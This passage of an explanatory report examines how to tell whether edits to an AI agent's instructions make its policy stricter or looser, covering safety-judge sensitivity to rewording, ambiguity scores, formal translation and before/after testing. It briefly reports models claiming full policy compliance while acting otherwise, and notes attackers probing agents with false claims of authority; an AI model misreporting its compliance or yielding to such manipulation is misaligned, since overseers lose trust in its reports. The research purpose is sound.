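| Do not open customer files | Do not open customer files unless necessary for the task | looser | definitely looser |
| Do not share sensitive data | Do not share sensitive data (passwords, bank details) | all four | depends on the reader |
| Do not give out customers' phone numbers | Respect customers' privacy | stricter or incomparable | depends on the reader |

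A reader who thinks only refunds under $200 are reasonable will find that edit (c) makes the policy stricter. One who accepts refunds up to $1,000 will find it looser, and one who sets the limit at $500 will find no change. If a reader ties the amount to the purchase, so that $600 is reasonable for a broken $600 laptop but $300 is unreasonable for a $40 kettle, the edit is incomparable.

Edit (c) has no single direction because it removes the dollar limit as well as adding the vague word "reasonable." Adding the vague word alone wouldn't cause this, since "a reasonable amount under $500" can't permit any refund that the original refused.

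Changing "must not" to "should avoid" either loosens a policy or leaves it unchanged, depending on the reader. Some readers treat "should avoid" as a polite prohibition, while others take it to allow exceptions for a good reason. It is hard to think of a reasonable reader who would find the new wording stricter. A definition can remove the doubt. Scott Bradner's 1997 guidelines for internet standards define "must not" as an absolute prohibition and say that "should not" leaves room for valid reasons to do the thing anyway. In a document that adopts those definitions, the edit makes the policy looser.

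Readers of the edit may also know more than the agent does. A lawyer who sees "must not" crossed out and "should avoid" written above it will assume that the editor wanted to change something. The agent normally sees only the new version, so it lacks that clue.

Adding "unless necessary for the task" to an absolute ban narrows it, much as edit (a) did, and definitely makes the policy looser. "Necessary" might mean that the agent can't finish the task without opening the file, or only that opening it would save time. Either way, the agent may now open some files that were off limits. But if a reader already assumed an unwritten exception for necessity, the edit only writes that exception down.

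Adding a list of examples to a rule can make a policy stricter or looser, depending on how the list is read. Suppose a rule forbids an agent from sharing sensitive data, and an edit adds a list of examples that includes bank details but not home addresses or medical details. Under Negative Implication, one of the twelve legal reading strategies that He and colleagues studied, the list is treated as complete, so the agent may now share home addresses and medical details. Under another strategy, General Terms, "sensitive data" keeps its full breadth and still covers them. For a reader who had never thought of bank details as sensitive, the list adds a prohibition. Writing "including but not limited to" before the list rules out the first reading, so the edit can no longer loosen the policy.

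The last edit replaces a specific ban with a general value. Someone who reads the value broadly will conclude that respecting privacy covers phone numbers and much else, such as what a customer bought, so the new policy is stricter. Another reader may agree about the purchases but see nothing disrespectful in giving a courier the customer's number to arrange a delivery. For that reader, the edit is incomparable, because the new policy is stricter about purchases and looser about phone numbers. A value is also easier than a flat ban to weigh against other values, so an agent that has to respect privacy and be helpful may give out a phone number because it decides that helpfulness matters more in that case.

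### A rewrite that turned a duty into a prohibition

Making a rule clearer can also make it stricter or looser. He et al. had a language model rewrite ambiguous rules so that different ways of interpreting them would lead to the same judgement. One original rule required a chatbot's response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The rewrite only forbids responses that promote or condone them. A bread recipe complies with the rewrite but, on a literal reading, breaks the original because it does nothing to oppose torture. The rewrite is looser because it drops the duty to speak out and keeps only a prohibition.

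Most of the seven people who checked this rewrite saw no substantial shift in meaning. He et al., who made the comparison, discuss the shift but swap the two versions, presenting the duty as the new wording. A busy reviewer could easily make the same mistake.

Another rewriting method changed the meaning much more. It turned a rule about minimising long-term risks for humanity into a plainly different policy, which required every response to include a song or rhyme promoting safety. Readers may well find it easier to agree on whether a response contains a song than on whether it minimises long-term risks.

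### How much models disagree about the same rule

Nobody can list every reasonable reading, but researchers can take a sample by asking several people or models to apply the same rule. He and colleagues count an interpreter as reasonable if it relies on the rule's text, has logical support for its approach and reasons consistently. They measure disagreement with entropy. If p(y) is the share of interpreters who give judgement y, the entropy is

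−Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

For yes/no judgements, this measure is 0 when all interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly. Among five interpreters, a 4–1 split gives 0.72 and a 3–2 split gives 0.97.

He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a list of principles for training the model. They then asked five other models whether the responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. The researchers also ran a larger test on 5,000 conversations, but only with the five most disputed rules, so the average entropy in that test, from 0.56 to 0.81, is weak evidence about a typical rule.

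The most disputed rule required responses to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment. The models failed to agree on it in 94% of conversations. Many of those conversations were presumably about something else, and the rule again has no default for that case, so the models had to decide whether a response that never mentions equality breaks it.

But when He and colleagues gave a single model the twelve legal strategies in turn, the same rule produced the least disagreement of all 56 rules. A rule's measured ambiguity can therefore depend heavily on whether the panel is made up of different models or one model given different instructions.

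Giving all five models the same interpretive strategy usually reduced disagreement, but not always. For a rule about preferring human control, Negative Implication lowered the entropy from 0.64 to 0.43, while a strategy of not stretching rules to cases they don't address raised it to 0.67. A company could use such guidance to narrow the range of readings, which would give more of its later edits a definite direction. But adding the guidance is itself an edit, and it may not have a single direction either. For example, "Interpret these rules broadly" widens permissions as well as prohibitions, so it will often make a policy stricter in some cases and looser in others.

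### The DELTA score

Dong and colleagues measure ambiguity with a score called DELTA, which depends on a chosen set of cases and raters. Each rater answers two questions about each case: whether the policy permits it and whether the policy prohibits it. If q is 1 for "yes, it permits this" and q′ is 1 for "yes, it prohibits this", with 0 for "no" in both cases, the rater's judgement is

x = (q + 1 − q′) / 2.

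Each rater gives a case 1 if the policy clearly permits it, 0 if the policy clearly prohibits it, and ½ if they think the policy does neither. The score for the case is 4x̄(1 − x̄), where x̄ is the average rating over all raters. The DELTA score is the average of these scores over all cases and runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose ten raters apply "refund a reasonable amount" to four requests, and none of them thinks the policy is silent:

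| Refund | Raters who say it is permitted | x̄ | Score for the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| $300 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| $450 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.84 |
| $600 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The DELTA score is 2.2 / 4 = 0.55. The original limit of $500 would score 0. But if the analyst had picked only refunds below $30, "a reasonable amount" would probably have scored 0 too. Dong and colleagues stress that scores can be compared only between policies tested with the same cases and raters.

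The score counts a case as ambiguous when the policy doesn't decide it. If all the raters agree that the homework policy neither permits nor prohibits the student's quiz, x̄ is ½ and the case gets the maximum score of 1. This makes sense for comparing policies, because an undecided case is a problem even when everyone agrees that it's undecided.

DELTA doesn't measure direction. An edit from "always give refunds" to "never give refunds" leaves the score at 0. But the judgements behind the score could show the direction. In Dong and colleagues' human study, each participant judged two policies on the same 20 cases. A reviewer could use this design for the old and new versions of a single policy, and check whether each participant also permitted under the old version every case they permit under the new one. That would be a small-scale version of the every-reading test, with each participant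 supplying one reading.

In the human study, 30 raters, split evenly among Republicans, Independents and Democrats, judged each of 20 invented university policies on free speech. Dong and colleagues also scored the policies using simulated raters, played by a language model. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That is a moderate result in a single subject area, but it was much better than the result of simply asking a model how ambiguous each policy was.

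Asking a model directly how ambiguous a rule is can go badly wrong, because vague-sounding rules aren't always the disputed ones. Dong and colleagues wrote ten policies that sound vague but lead simulated raters to the same decisions, and ten that sound concrete but divide them. DELTA ranked the first ten as the least ambiguous, while a model's direct ratings put the policies in nearly the reverse order. The researchers designed these examples to mislead direct ratings, so they don't show how often such policies occur, but they do show that replacing a vague phrase with a precise-sounding one can increase disagreement.

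### Combining several principles

Readers who agree about each principle can still disagree about what the whole list requires. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, studied lists of principles that software had extracted from people's choices between pairs of chatbot responses. A model judged which response each principle favoured, and the researchers then tried several ways of turning a list into a final choice. A language model that read the whole list made the same choice as a majority vote of the principles in 73% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

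Part of that gap may come from the language model interpreting the principles differently when they are presented together. Comparing two mechanical executors avoids this problem because both start from the same judgements. One took a majority vote, and the other followed whichever applicable principle had been most accurate on earlier data. They agreed in 83% of cases, so the method of combining the principles changed the answer about one time in six.

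Clifford and colleagues separately tested whether different models agree about which response a single principle favours. The models agreed about 73% of the time, while one model agreed with its own earlier judgements about 81% of the time. Much of the disagreement between models could therefore come from individual models judging inconsistently. Rewriting the principles raised agreement between the language model and the majority vote to 78%, but made little difference to agreement between models.

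These figures are about choosing the better of two responses, so they don't estimate how often readers would disagree about whether an agent may do something. But they support Clifford and colleagues' conclusion that a list of principles should be evaluated together with whatever applies it. So replacing the model that reads a policy can change the policy's permitted set as much as editing the wording can.

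### Changes that are plainly stricter or looser

People can often see at once whether a change of wording makes a policy stricter or looser, as when a system prompt's refund limit drops from $500 to $200. The every-reading test gives the same answer for this edit and many others. It shows at least that the policy became no looser, or that it became no stricter, whenever an editor adds a condition to a permission, adds an exception to a prohibition, or changes only a number, provided that the change doesn't alter how people read the other words.

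The test can also be too demanding. If one eccentric but defensible reading makes an edit stricter, the edit doesn't count as definitely looser, even if it is looser in every case anyone cares about. Using Hart's distinction, a reviewer could compare the two versions only on the clear cases and report the doubtful ones separately. Alternatively, the reviewer could report the share of readers who find the edit looser, but somebody would have to choose the readers, much as somebody had to choose the weights for different harms.

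The objection is weakest when an edit replaces one kind of wording with another, such as a number with a standard or a ban with a value. People may feel just as sure about these edits, but that confidence can come from choosing one reading without noticing. We would need experiments to find out how often people and models judge the direction correctly.

Even when the direction of a change is clear, its size may not be. Adding "unless necessary for the task" to a ban on opening customer files clearly loosens the ban. But an agent that reads "necessary" strictly might open a few files a month, while one that reads it broadly could open nearly all of them.

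## How well people and language models judge the direction of a wording change

A reviewer can judge an edit to a written rule by applying both versions to the same cases, by reading them side by side, or by translating both into formal rules and comparing the results. Researchers have tested each method, though mostly on texts other than an agent's own instructions. Models almost always noticed a large change in strictness but were much less reliable on small edits. People often saw changes that weren't there.

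### Applying both versions to the same cases

Safety evaluators often use a language model as a judge. The judge reads a policy and a trace of an agent's actions, then decides whether the agent behaved safely. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) edited the policy but kept the traces fixed, so only the new wording or chance could change a verdict. Their main test used four small, cheap models and up to 500 traces per model.

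Some of the edits were supposed to change nothing. One kind restructured sentences, for example by switching between active and passive voice. Another swapped phrases of equal force, such as "must not" and "is prohibited from". A third moved exceptions out of the rules they belonged to and into a section at the front. A language model wrote these rewrites, and three people compared them with the original on six features:

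- how forceful the rules are
- what behaviour they cover
- which exceptions they allow
- who bears the burden of proof
- what the default decision is
- how much risk counts as a violation

A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three people found all six features unchanged. On the first attempt, 97% of the rewrites passed, and the model redid the rest until they passed.

The list leaves out which rule prevails when two conflict. Weng and colleagues stipulate that clause order implies no priority, but a judge that gives more weight to the opening section would find a real change when the exceptions move there. They concede that the move may change which obligation stands out.

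Other edits were meant to change the policy's meaning. One weakened "must not" to "should avoid". The largest replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks, changing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations".

Models don't always repeat their own verdicts, so the researchers also ran each unedited prompt three times. They then calculated

excess changes = (share of verdicts that change after the edit) − (share that change with no edit).

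The table shows excess changes for two of the small edits and the plain share of changed verdicts for the strict-to-lenient switch. A negative figure means fewer verdicts changed after the edit than on a rerun. GPT-5.6-sol is a larger OpenAI model that the researchers added as a check.

| Judge | Changes with no edit | Exceptions moved to the front | "Must not" to "should avoid" | Strict to lenient |
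|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 4.9% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 9.1% | −2.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 6.6% | 6.1% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 1.2% | 59.0% |

The five judges got the direction of the large change right. When the lenient policy replaced the strict one, 516 of their verdicts changed, and 515 of those went from unsafe to safe. Applying both policies to the same 200 traces revealed the direction without any judge having to say which policy was stricter.

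Among the small edits, moving the exceptions changed more verdicts in all four small models than weakening "must not" to "should avoid" did, although only the weaker wording could make the policy looser. A low figure for "should avoid" isn't necessarily a mistake, because some readers treat the phrase as a polite prohibition. But a reviewer who ranked these edits by how many verdicts they changed would think that moving the exceptions, a cosmetic edit, mattered more.

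Weng and colleagues conclude that judges react to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength". This fits the small edits, but not the strict-to-lenient switch, which changed 32% to 71% of verdicts. The abstract gives 9.1% as the largest excess from an equivalent rewrite, but the paper's results include 10.4% for Gemini after the rewrite that restructured sentences.

Chance variation limits what this method can detect. GPT-5.4-mini would change about 14 verdicts out of 200 with no edit, so the method would miss an edit that loosened the policy for three of the 200 cases. Presentation can also push verdicts in one direction. When a rewrite listed the conditions for a "safe" verdict before those for "unsafe", three of the four small models gave more "safe" verdicts. Adding version numbers and notes about a review committee pushed verdicts towards "unsafe".

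### Clear cases and the larger model

Some of these changes might be excusable, because a judge could reasonably go either way on a borderline trace. In one of the two collections, each trace has two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard. Weng and colleagues call a case clear if the labels agree. In one clear case, an agent correctly refuses an illegal request. A judge rated this unsafe on every run with the original policy, then safe after a rewrite moved an irrelevant exception to the front. The new verdict is better, but nothing in the rewrite justifies the change.

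For the small models, 18% to 43% of all changed verdicts occurred in clear cases with equivalent rewrites. The researchers treat this as an upper bound. Leaving out rewrites that moved exceptions lowered the range to 15.1% to 34.4%.

These shares include verdict changes that would have happened anyway. Three of the five kinds of rewrite were equivalent and about half of the cases were clear, so a judge that changed its verdicts at random would put about 30% of the changes in this category. The excess on clear cases alone is a better measure. It ranged from 2.7% to 6.5% and was statistically significant for all four models, so wording affects small judges even when the right answer is clear.

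By the same arithmetic, the larger model looks better than the paper's rating suggests. GPT-5.6-sol showed no excess changes after equivalent rewrites, and all 118 of its changes after the strict-to-lenient switch were in the expected direction. Weng and colleagues still call it "fragile" and give it 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, only because 31% of its changed verdicts under equivalent rewrites fell on clear cases. That share is about what chance would produce. The model's verdicts probably vary from run to run and aren't particularly sensitive to wording. This is only one model, though, tested on 200 traces.

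A reviewer who has to use small models could ask several of them, because different models changed their verdicts on different cases. For every pair of models, both changed on fewer than a fifth of the cases where at least one did. Testing a judge once and then trusting it is riskier, because its reliability depends on the policy. Among the small models, equivalent rewrites affected GPT-5.4-mini least on the main policy but most when the researchers repeated the test with another policy.

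### Naming the direction of a change

Experts find it hard to say directly how a new text changes an old one. In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, Chang, Ang and Sun (2026) collected 1,000 pairs of paragraphs, one earlier and one later, from Chinese government directives. Experts decided whether both paragraphs were about the same policy and, if so, whether the later one continued, expanded, restricted or reversed the earlier one.

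Two experts independently labelled 119 of the pairs and chose the same label for 75.6% of them. That sounds respectable, but some agreement happens by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The chance agreement, p_e, is how often the experts would agree if each used every label as often as before but assigned the labels at random. Here p_e is about 0.48, because both experts marked roughly two thirds of the pairs as unrelated and would often agree on that label by chance. Their actual agreement was about 27 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 52, which gives κ = 0.527.

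The unrelated pairs account for much of even this modest figure. For 20 pairs, both experts chose "continued", "expanded" or "restricted", but they chose the same label for only 7. Random guessing among three equally common labels would also produce about 7 matches. Twenty pairs are too few to prove that experts can't tell these labels apart, but the result gives no sign that they can. Reversals were easier because the later directive often uses a word like "repeal" and cites the old document's number.

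Comparing two versions of an agent's instructions should be easier than comparing these directives, which could be years apart and often shared little wording. A diff shows a reviewer exactly which words are new.

Models without special training did worse than the experts. The best was Qwen3-32B, an open model, which agreed with the experts' labels at κ = 0.337. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 0.256 and 0.282. None of these is a current model, so the best models of late 2026 may do better. Chang and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, on the experts' labels, and it reached 0.524 on pairs it hadn't seen in training.

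This nearly equals the experts' 0.527, but the two figures measure different things. The model's score is its agreement with labels that experts assigned under an earlier, looser rule about which directives were related. The 0.527 is the agreement between two experts who used a stricter rule. Those two agreed with the earlier labels about relatedness for fewer than half of the pairs. The trained model had learned to reproduce one set of labels, including its conventions, while an untrained model might sometimes have been marked wrong for following the stricter rule.

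Much of the untrained models' error came from misjudging whether two directives were related at all, which isn't in question for two versions of the same policy. When the researchers supplied the right answer to that part, Qwen3-32B's kappa rose to 0.576. When untrained models correctly recognised a pair as related, they chose the right label 49% to 61% of the time, compared with 76% for the trained model.

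RegTrack, a 2026 benchmark by Yu, Li and Ostarek, tests the related skill of sorting changes in legal texts into fine-grained classes. Chang and colleagues contrast this with their own labels, which give the direction of a change rather than the type of edit.

### Why a "restriction" can make a policy looser

In the Chinese benchmark, a later directive counts as a restriction if it narrows coverage, relaxes obligations or lowers stringency, and as an expansion if it does the opposite. These labels don't correspond to "stricter" and "looser". For example, officials in Guangdong applied special electricity prices to the steel industry and later exempted several named companies. Under the experts' guide, this is a restriction because the policy covers fewer companies, but an exempted mill that had been paying a higher price would say the rules had become looser.

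Conversely, when a government adds requirements, the guide calls the change an expansion, even though it makes the rules stricter. For example, one ministry issued guidance on managing village water supplies and, a year later, added staffing standards for the water stations.

Scope and strictness are separate questions, and the answer to one doesn't determine the other:

| Edit to the refund agent's policy | Scope of the edited rule | Effect on the policy |
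|---|---|---|
| The permission to refund covers fewer customers | narrower | stricter |
| The ban on refunds covers fewer customers | narrower | looser |
| The duty to report fraud covers fewer cases | narrower | looser |

We therefore can't treat a model's score on this benchmark as its accuracy in judging strictness. If we converted every "restriction" into "stricter", we would get the last two rows of the table backwards.

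The benchmark also has no label for incomparable changes, so the experts had to give a single label even to pairs in which the later directive was broader in one respect and narrower in another. This may explain some of their disagreements. A reviewer can avoid both problems by checking separately, as the solver does, what the edit newly allows and what it newly refuses.

### People comparing two equivalent policies

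People find it hard to tell what an edit newly allows and what it newly forbids, even when the policies are formal. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) showed 41 graduate students and software engineers two AWS permission policies and asked them to list the files that had become accessible and the files that no longer were. The correct answer to both was "none", because the policies allowed exactly the same requests despite their different wording.

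Only 18 of the 41 (43.9%) recognised that the new policy added no access, and 16 (39.0%) that it removed none. Many others listed changes that weren't there. Their average confidence was 2.81 out of 5, so at least some of them suspected they might be wrong.

The participants then repeated the task with PolicySummarizer, a program that describes in readable form which requests one policy allows and another doesn't. This time 39 (95.1%) got the first question right and 38 (92.7%) the second. PolicySummarizer starts with an exact automaton like the one Quacky uses for counting and converts it into a text pattern. Exact patterns can be unreadable. The pattern for a musician's policy that made one folder of songs and one folder of lyrics public was more than 4,000 characters long. A language model therefore shortens the pattern, and the program counts how many requests the short and exact versions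 have in common. If the overlap is below a threshold the user chooses, the program shows the exact pattern instead.

That last check is necessary. Vatsa and colleagues had the model write short patterns describing what altered policies newly allowed. Of the 340 patterns, 298 were exactly right, but 25 had almost nothing in common with the real difference. Without the check, a reviewer would have read a clear but almost entirely wrong account of those 25 edits.

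Everyone worked with the raw policies first, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the same task twice. The researchers estimate that a second look alone would have raised the scores to about 29 out of 41, well short of 38. A larger limitation is that the program practically displays the answer, so the study mainly shows that people can read its output. The study also used a single pair of policies with no difference between them, so it measured how often people report a change that isn't there, but not how often they miss a real loosening.

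### Translating English into formal rules

A tool like PolicySummarizer needs formal policies, so the obvious way to compare two versions of a rule in English is to translate both and compare the translations. AgentCore can already translate English into Cedar, and AWS tells authors to check that the generated policies match what they meant.

Older models needed a lot of help to turn English into an accurate policy. In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (Vatsa, Patel and Eiers, 2025), a software engineer described 47 AWS policies in loose English, and GPT-4 wrote a policy from each description. Most of the results were incomparable with the original policies. When the engineer instead used a structured notation, with lines like `ALLOW user:alice READ bucket:public-bucket/`, GPT-4 produced a precise policy in most cases, but the engineer had already done much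 of the translation by writing in that notation.

In the PolicySummarizer paper, Vatsa and colleagues asked newer models to explain each of 587 AWS policies in English and then, in a fresh conversation, to rebuild the policy from their own explanation alone. Most of the models trained to reason step by step rebuilt an equivalent policy 86% to 94% of the time, but one of them, a Claude model, did so only 36% of the time. Models without such training succeeded 15% to 46% of the time.

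The models' explanations of the rebuilt policies closely resembled their first explanations, even for the Claude model that usually got the policy wrong. So a reviewer can't rely on comparing a model's summaries of the old and new versions, because two policies can differ in what they allow and still have nearly identical summaries.

### What happens when the wording changes

A system can translate accurately and still be sensitive to phrasing. *TEXT2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined several language models to translate requirements into NGAC, a US standard that represents permissions as links between groups of users and groups of resources. In a test on 714 sentences about hospital records, conference management and course registration, the output exactly matched the human translation for 97.3% to 99.6% of the sentences, depending on the collection.

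They then had one model paraphrase about 40 sentences from each of three collections and another check that the meaning stayed the same. The table shows how often the translations matched the human ones. The last column shows the drop that remained when they accepted synonyms and other harmless naming differences.

| Translator and collection | Original wording | Paraphrase | Drop with synonyms accepted |
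|---|---|---|---|
| One model, hospital records | 58.3% | 8.3% | 19.4 points |
| One model, conference management | 89.5% | 47.4% | 18.4 points |
| One model, course registration | 58.3% | 22.2% | 13.9 points |
| Full system, conference management | 47.4% | 21.1% | 7.9 points |

Naming mismatches caused about half or more of each drop. If a paraphrase said "submit" where the original said "send", the system created a permission to submit, which didn't match the expected permission to send. With these mismatches excluded, the last two drops are uncertain enough to be consistent with no drop, but in the first two, rewording still made the single model's translations worse.

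In the same table, the full system scored only 47.4% on the original wording, far below the 98.1% it scored earlier on the same collection. Habib and colleagues used fewer models for the paraphrase test, and the companies behind those models had since updated them. One model's accuracy on the hospital records similarly fell from 80.8% to 58.5% between two versions. A team that translated its policy last year and translates the new version today may therefore find differences caused by changes in the translating model rather than in the policy.

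### How two translations create or hide a difference

A solver compares the formulas it receives, so its answer applies to the English only if both translations are right, or wrong in the same way. If a system translates each sentence correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of translating a whole 50-sentence policy correctly, and about a 13% chance of translating both versions without error.

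Some translation errors create a difference that isn't in the English. If an editor changes "the agent may send reports" to "the agent may submit reports" for style, a translator may treat sending and submitting as separate actions. The solver will then classify the edit as incomparable, because each version allows something that the other doesn't.

Ambiguous grammar can have the same effect without any edit. AWS advises authors not to write conditions of the form "A or B and C". Suppose a shop allows a refund if the amount is under $100 or the customer has a receipt and a manager approves. There are two ways to translate this:

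- (under $100 or receipt) and approval
- under $100 or (receipt and approval)

The second formula allows everything the first one does, and also an $80 refund without approval. If a model picks the first formula for the old version and the second for the new one, the solver will correctly prove that the second formula is looser, even though the English is the same in both versions.

A translation error can also add a permission that the original policy doesn't grant. One hospital rule required staff to enter a patient's ID number and then "enter or edit demographic information". The system applied "edit" to the ID number too, which gave staff permission to change it. Habib and colleagues caught the error because their software looks for contradictions, and another sentence barred everyone from editing the number. If the error had occurred only in the translation of a new version, and no other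 sentence had contradicted it, the edit would have looked like a loosening.

Other translation errors hide a real difference. Suppose an edit narrows an agent's access from a customer's whole record to the phone number. If the translator writes a permission for the whole record for both versions, the solver will report that they are equivalent. Software has trouble detecting such errors because the rule is still well formed. Habib and colleagues inserted 120 of them into translated policies by replacing a specific item with the broader category that contains it, and their automatic checks caught 11.

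A simple additional check did much better. It flags rules that apply to a broad category when the original sentence names something more specific within it. It caught 114 of the 120 errors and wrongly flagged only 2.3% to 5.3% of the sound rules. It works because it compares the rule with the original English, while the other checks mostly looked at the structure of the translation.

### What a shared vocabulary and human confirmation repair

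The easiest fix is to translate each unchanged sentence only once and use the result in both versions. The translations can then differ only in sentences the editor changed, and the "A or B and C" problem disappears unless the edit affects that sentence. This also enforces the requirement that words have the same reading in both versions. If the edit changes a definition, however, it may change the meaning of sentences elsewhere, and the team would need to translate those again.

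A shared vocabulary helps with the edited sentences. Habib and colleagues give their system a glossary for each field and have it merge different names for the same thing, such as "patient" and "patients". Cedar's schema has a similar effect because it fixes the list of actions that can be used in rules. If the only available action is "send report", the translator has to map both "send" and "submit" to it, which removes the false difference between them.

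But a shared vocabulary can also hide an edit. In a payments policy, "send a payment" might mean moving the money, while "submit a payment" means asking a manager to approve it. Changing "send" to "submit" would then tighten the policy, but the two versions would look the same in a vocabulary with a single payment action. Someone who knows the business has to decide which words mean the same thing. A shared vocabulary also doesn't settle where the brackets go, or whether a permission covers a whole record or one field of it.

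These remaining errors are a reason to involve a person, and Habib and colleagues intend experts to review their system's output. Experts don't always agree either. When a second person sorted the same sentences into permissions, prohibitions and other kinds of rule, agreement with the original labels was κ = 0.84 overall but only 0.70 for the conference system.

A witness is easier for the reviewer to check than a formula. For example, the software could report that the new version allows an $80 refund without a manager's approval and that the old one doesn't. Someone who knows that the sentence about approval hasn't changed will see at once that the translation is wrong.

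This works for differences that a translation has created, but when a translation hides a difference, there is no witness. An "equivalent" result therefore needs its own check, using requests chosen from the English edit. For the edit that narrowed access to just the phone number, a reviewer could ask whether the agent may still read a customer's home address. The new wording forbids this, so if the translated policy allows it, the two versions weren't equivalent.

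## Comparing what the agent does before and after an edit

Reviewers can avoid translation by running the agent. They give it the same tasks under the old and new versions of its instructions, then record which actions it newly takes and which it newly refuses. This tests the wording together with the model that applies it, so it can reveal effects that nobody would think to look for in the text, but only in the cases that reviewers try.

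### Choosing the scenarios

Suppose the refund limit is in the agent's system prompt, and the shop makes edit (c), which replaces "$500" with "a reasonable amount". A tester builds a copy of the shop in which refunds move no real money, writes a set of customer requests, and runs each request under both versions of the prompt. If the requests differed, the agent might get easier customers under one version and seem to have changed when it hadn't.

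Most requests are no help in judging this edit, because a sensible agent will pay a $20 refund and refuse a $50,000 one under either version. The useful requests are the ones the agent would decide differently under the two versions, such as a $600 refund for a broken laptop or a $300 refund for a $40 kettle. If one past request in 200 is like this, a random sample of 100 has a 61% chance of containing none.

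In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), participants rewrote a model's instructions, and the researchers compared its answers to 20 separate questions before and after. In the group with the basic interface, four people's rewrites changed none of the 20 outcomes. Either those rewrites had no effect on the model's behavior, or they affected it in ways the questions didn't test.

Test cases written for the edit will exaggerate how often it changes the agent's behavior, so the tester also needs a sample of ordinary requests. A third set, on topics the edit isn't meant to affect, such as delivery addresses, can reveal side effects.

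The tester should record what the agent does, because its own reports of compliance are a poor guide. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang and Hsu (2026) ran 5,760 compliance tests across 12 regulated fields. Every model reported full compliance with the policy, but their decisions under pressure differed. To find out whether the agent made a refund, the tester can check a log of tool calls instead of using an unreliable model judge. The tester still has to separate refusals from failures, since an agent may miss a refund because it misread the order number.

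### Counting changes in both directions

Suppose the tester runs 1,000 scenarios once under each version and gets these results:

| | New version permits | New version refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version permits** | 480 | 10 |
| **Old version refuses** | 30 | 480 |

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, proposes tracking the share of requests whose outcome differs between versions, which here is 4%. This share doesn't show whether the agent became stricter or looser, so the tester also has to split the 40 changed outcomes into new permissions (30) and new refusals (10).

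McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether such an uneven split could be luck. If the edit had no overall direction, each changed scenario would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance that 40 tosses split at least as unevenly as 30 to 10 is

p = 2 × [C(40, 0) + C(40, 1) + … + C(40, 10)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.002,

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k tosses out of 40. This is strong evidence that the new version permits more of these scenarios overall.

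However, a higher total doesn't make an edit looser by inclusion. If even one of the ten new refusals is real, the two versions are incomparable in practice, no matter how small the p-value is. The test can also miss a drastic edit. If an edit produced 200 new permissions and 200 new refusals, p would be 1 even though 400 decisions had changed.

Changes in both directions are common when people or models revise prompts. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 improve the instructions of smaller models and checked each answer before and after. In one test, the smaller model had to decide whether 49 courtroom statements were hearsay. After the revision, eight answers went from wrong to right and nine went from right to wrong, so 17 answers changed but the number correct fell by only one. In five of the nine setups, the number of changed answers was at least five times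 the net change. The study measured correctness rather than refusals, but a team that reported only an overall refusal rate would also miss changes that cancel out.

### Separating real changes from chance

The tester should also run the old version twice, as the researchers who tested model judges did, to see how many decisions change by chance. In a small check of this kind by Mitra and Mahmud, rerunning one unchanged prompt changed 1 of 42 outcomes, while editing a prompt changed 10 of 42, although the two comparisons started from different prompts.

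If 2% of the refund agent's decisions changed between two runs of the old version, that would be 20 scenarios in 1,000, probably about ten in each direction. All ten new refusals could be chance, and the edit might only have loosened the policy. To find out, the tester can repeat the ten scenarios with new refusals, say 20 times under each version. If the old version pays a particular refund in 19 of 20 runs and the new one in 2 of 20, the change is almost certainly real. If the figures are 12 and 9, chance could easily explain the difference.

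This suggests a definition of "stricter" for agents that don't always make the same decision in the same scenario. Let q(x) be the probability that the agent carries out the requested action in scenario x. Its behaviour has become stricter if q_new(x) ≤ q_old(x) for every scenario and q_new(x) < q_old(x) for at least one. If q can only be 0 or 1, this is the same as comparing permitted sets.

Estimating these probabilities is expensive. In *AgentAssay*, which describes a system for retesting agents after a change, Bhardwaj (2026) calculates that reliably detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario. At $5 to $15 per run, one check of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. By the standard formula, 100 runs is about right for a drop from 90% to 80% if the tester already knows the old rate. If both rates are unknown, each version needs more than 200 runs.

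Bhardwaj's system reduces the number of runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear, and it reports "inconclusive" when there have been too few runs to decide. But it defines a regression as a fall in the success rate, so a team that wants to know the direction of a change would have to test separately for a rise and a fall in each scenario.

### What 300 clean runs leave open

Suppose the agent makes no forbidden refunds in 300 runs. If its true rate of forbidden refunds were q, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when q is 1%. So 300 clean runs are still compatible with a rate of 1%. At that rate, an agent that handles 10,000 such requests a day would make about 100 forbidden refunds. Ruling out rates above 0.1% by the same 5% standard would take about 3,000 clean runs.

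Even that limit applies only to the mix of requests in the test. If no test customer claims to be the shop's lawyer, the agent could get a perfect result and still break the rule every time a real customer makes that claim, and an attacker will look for such cases.

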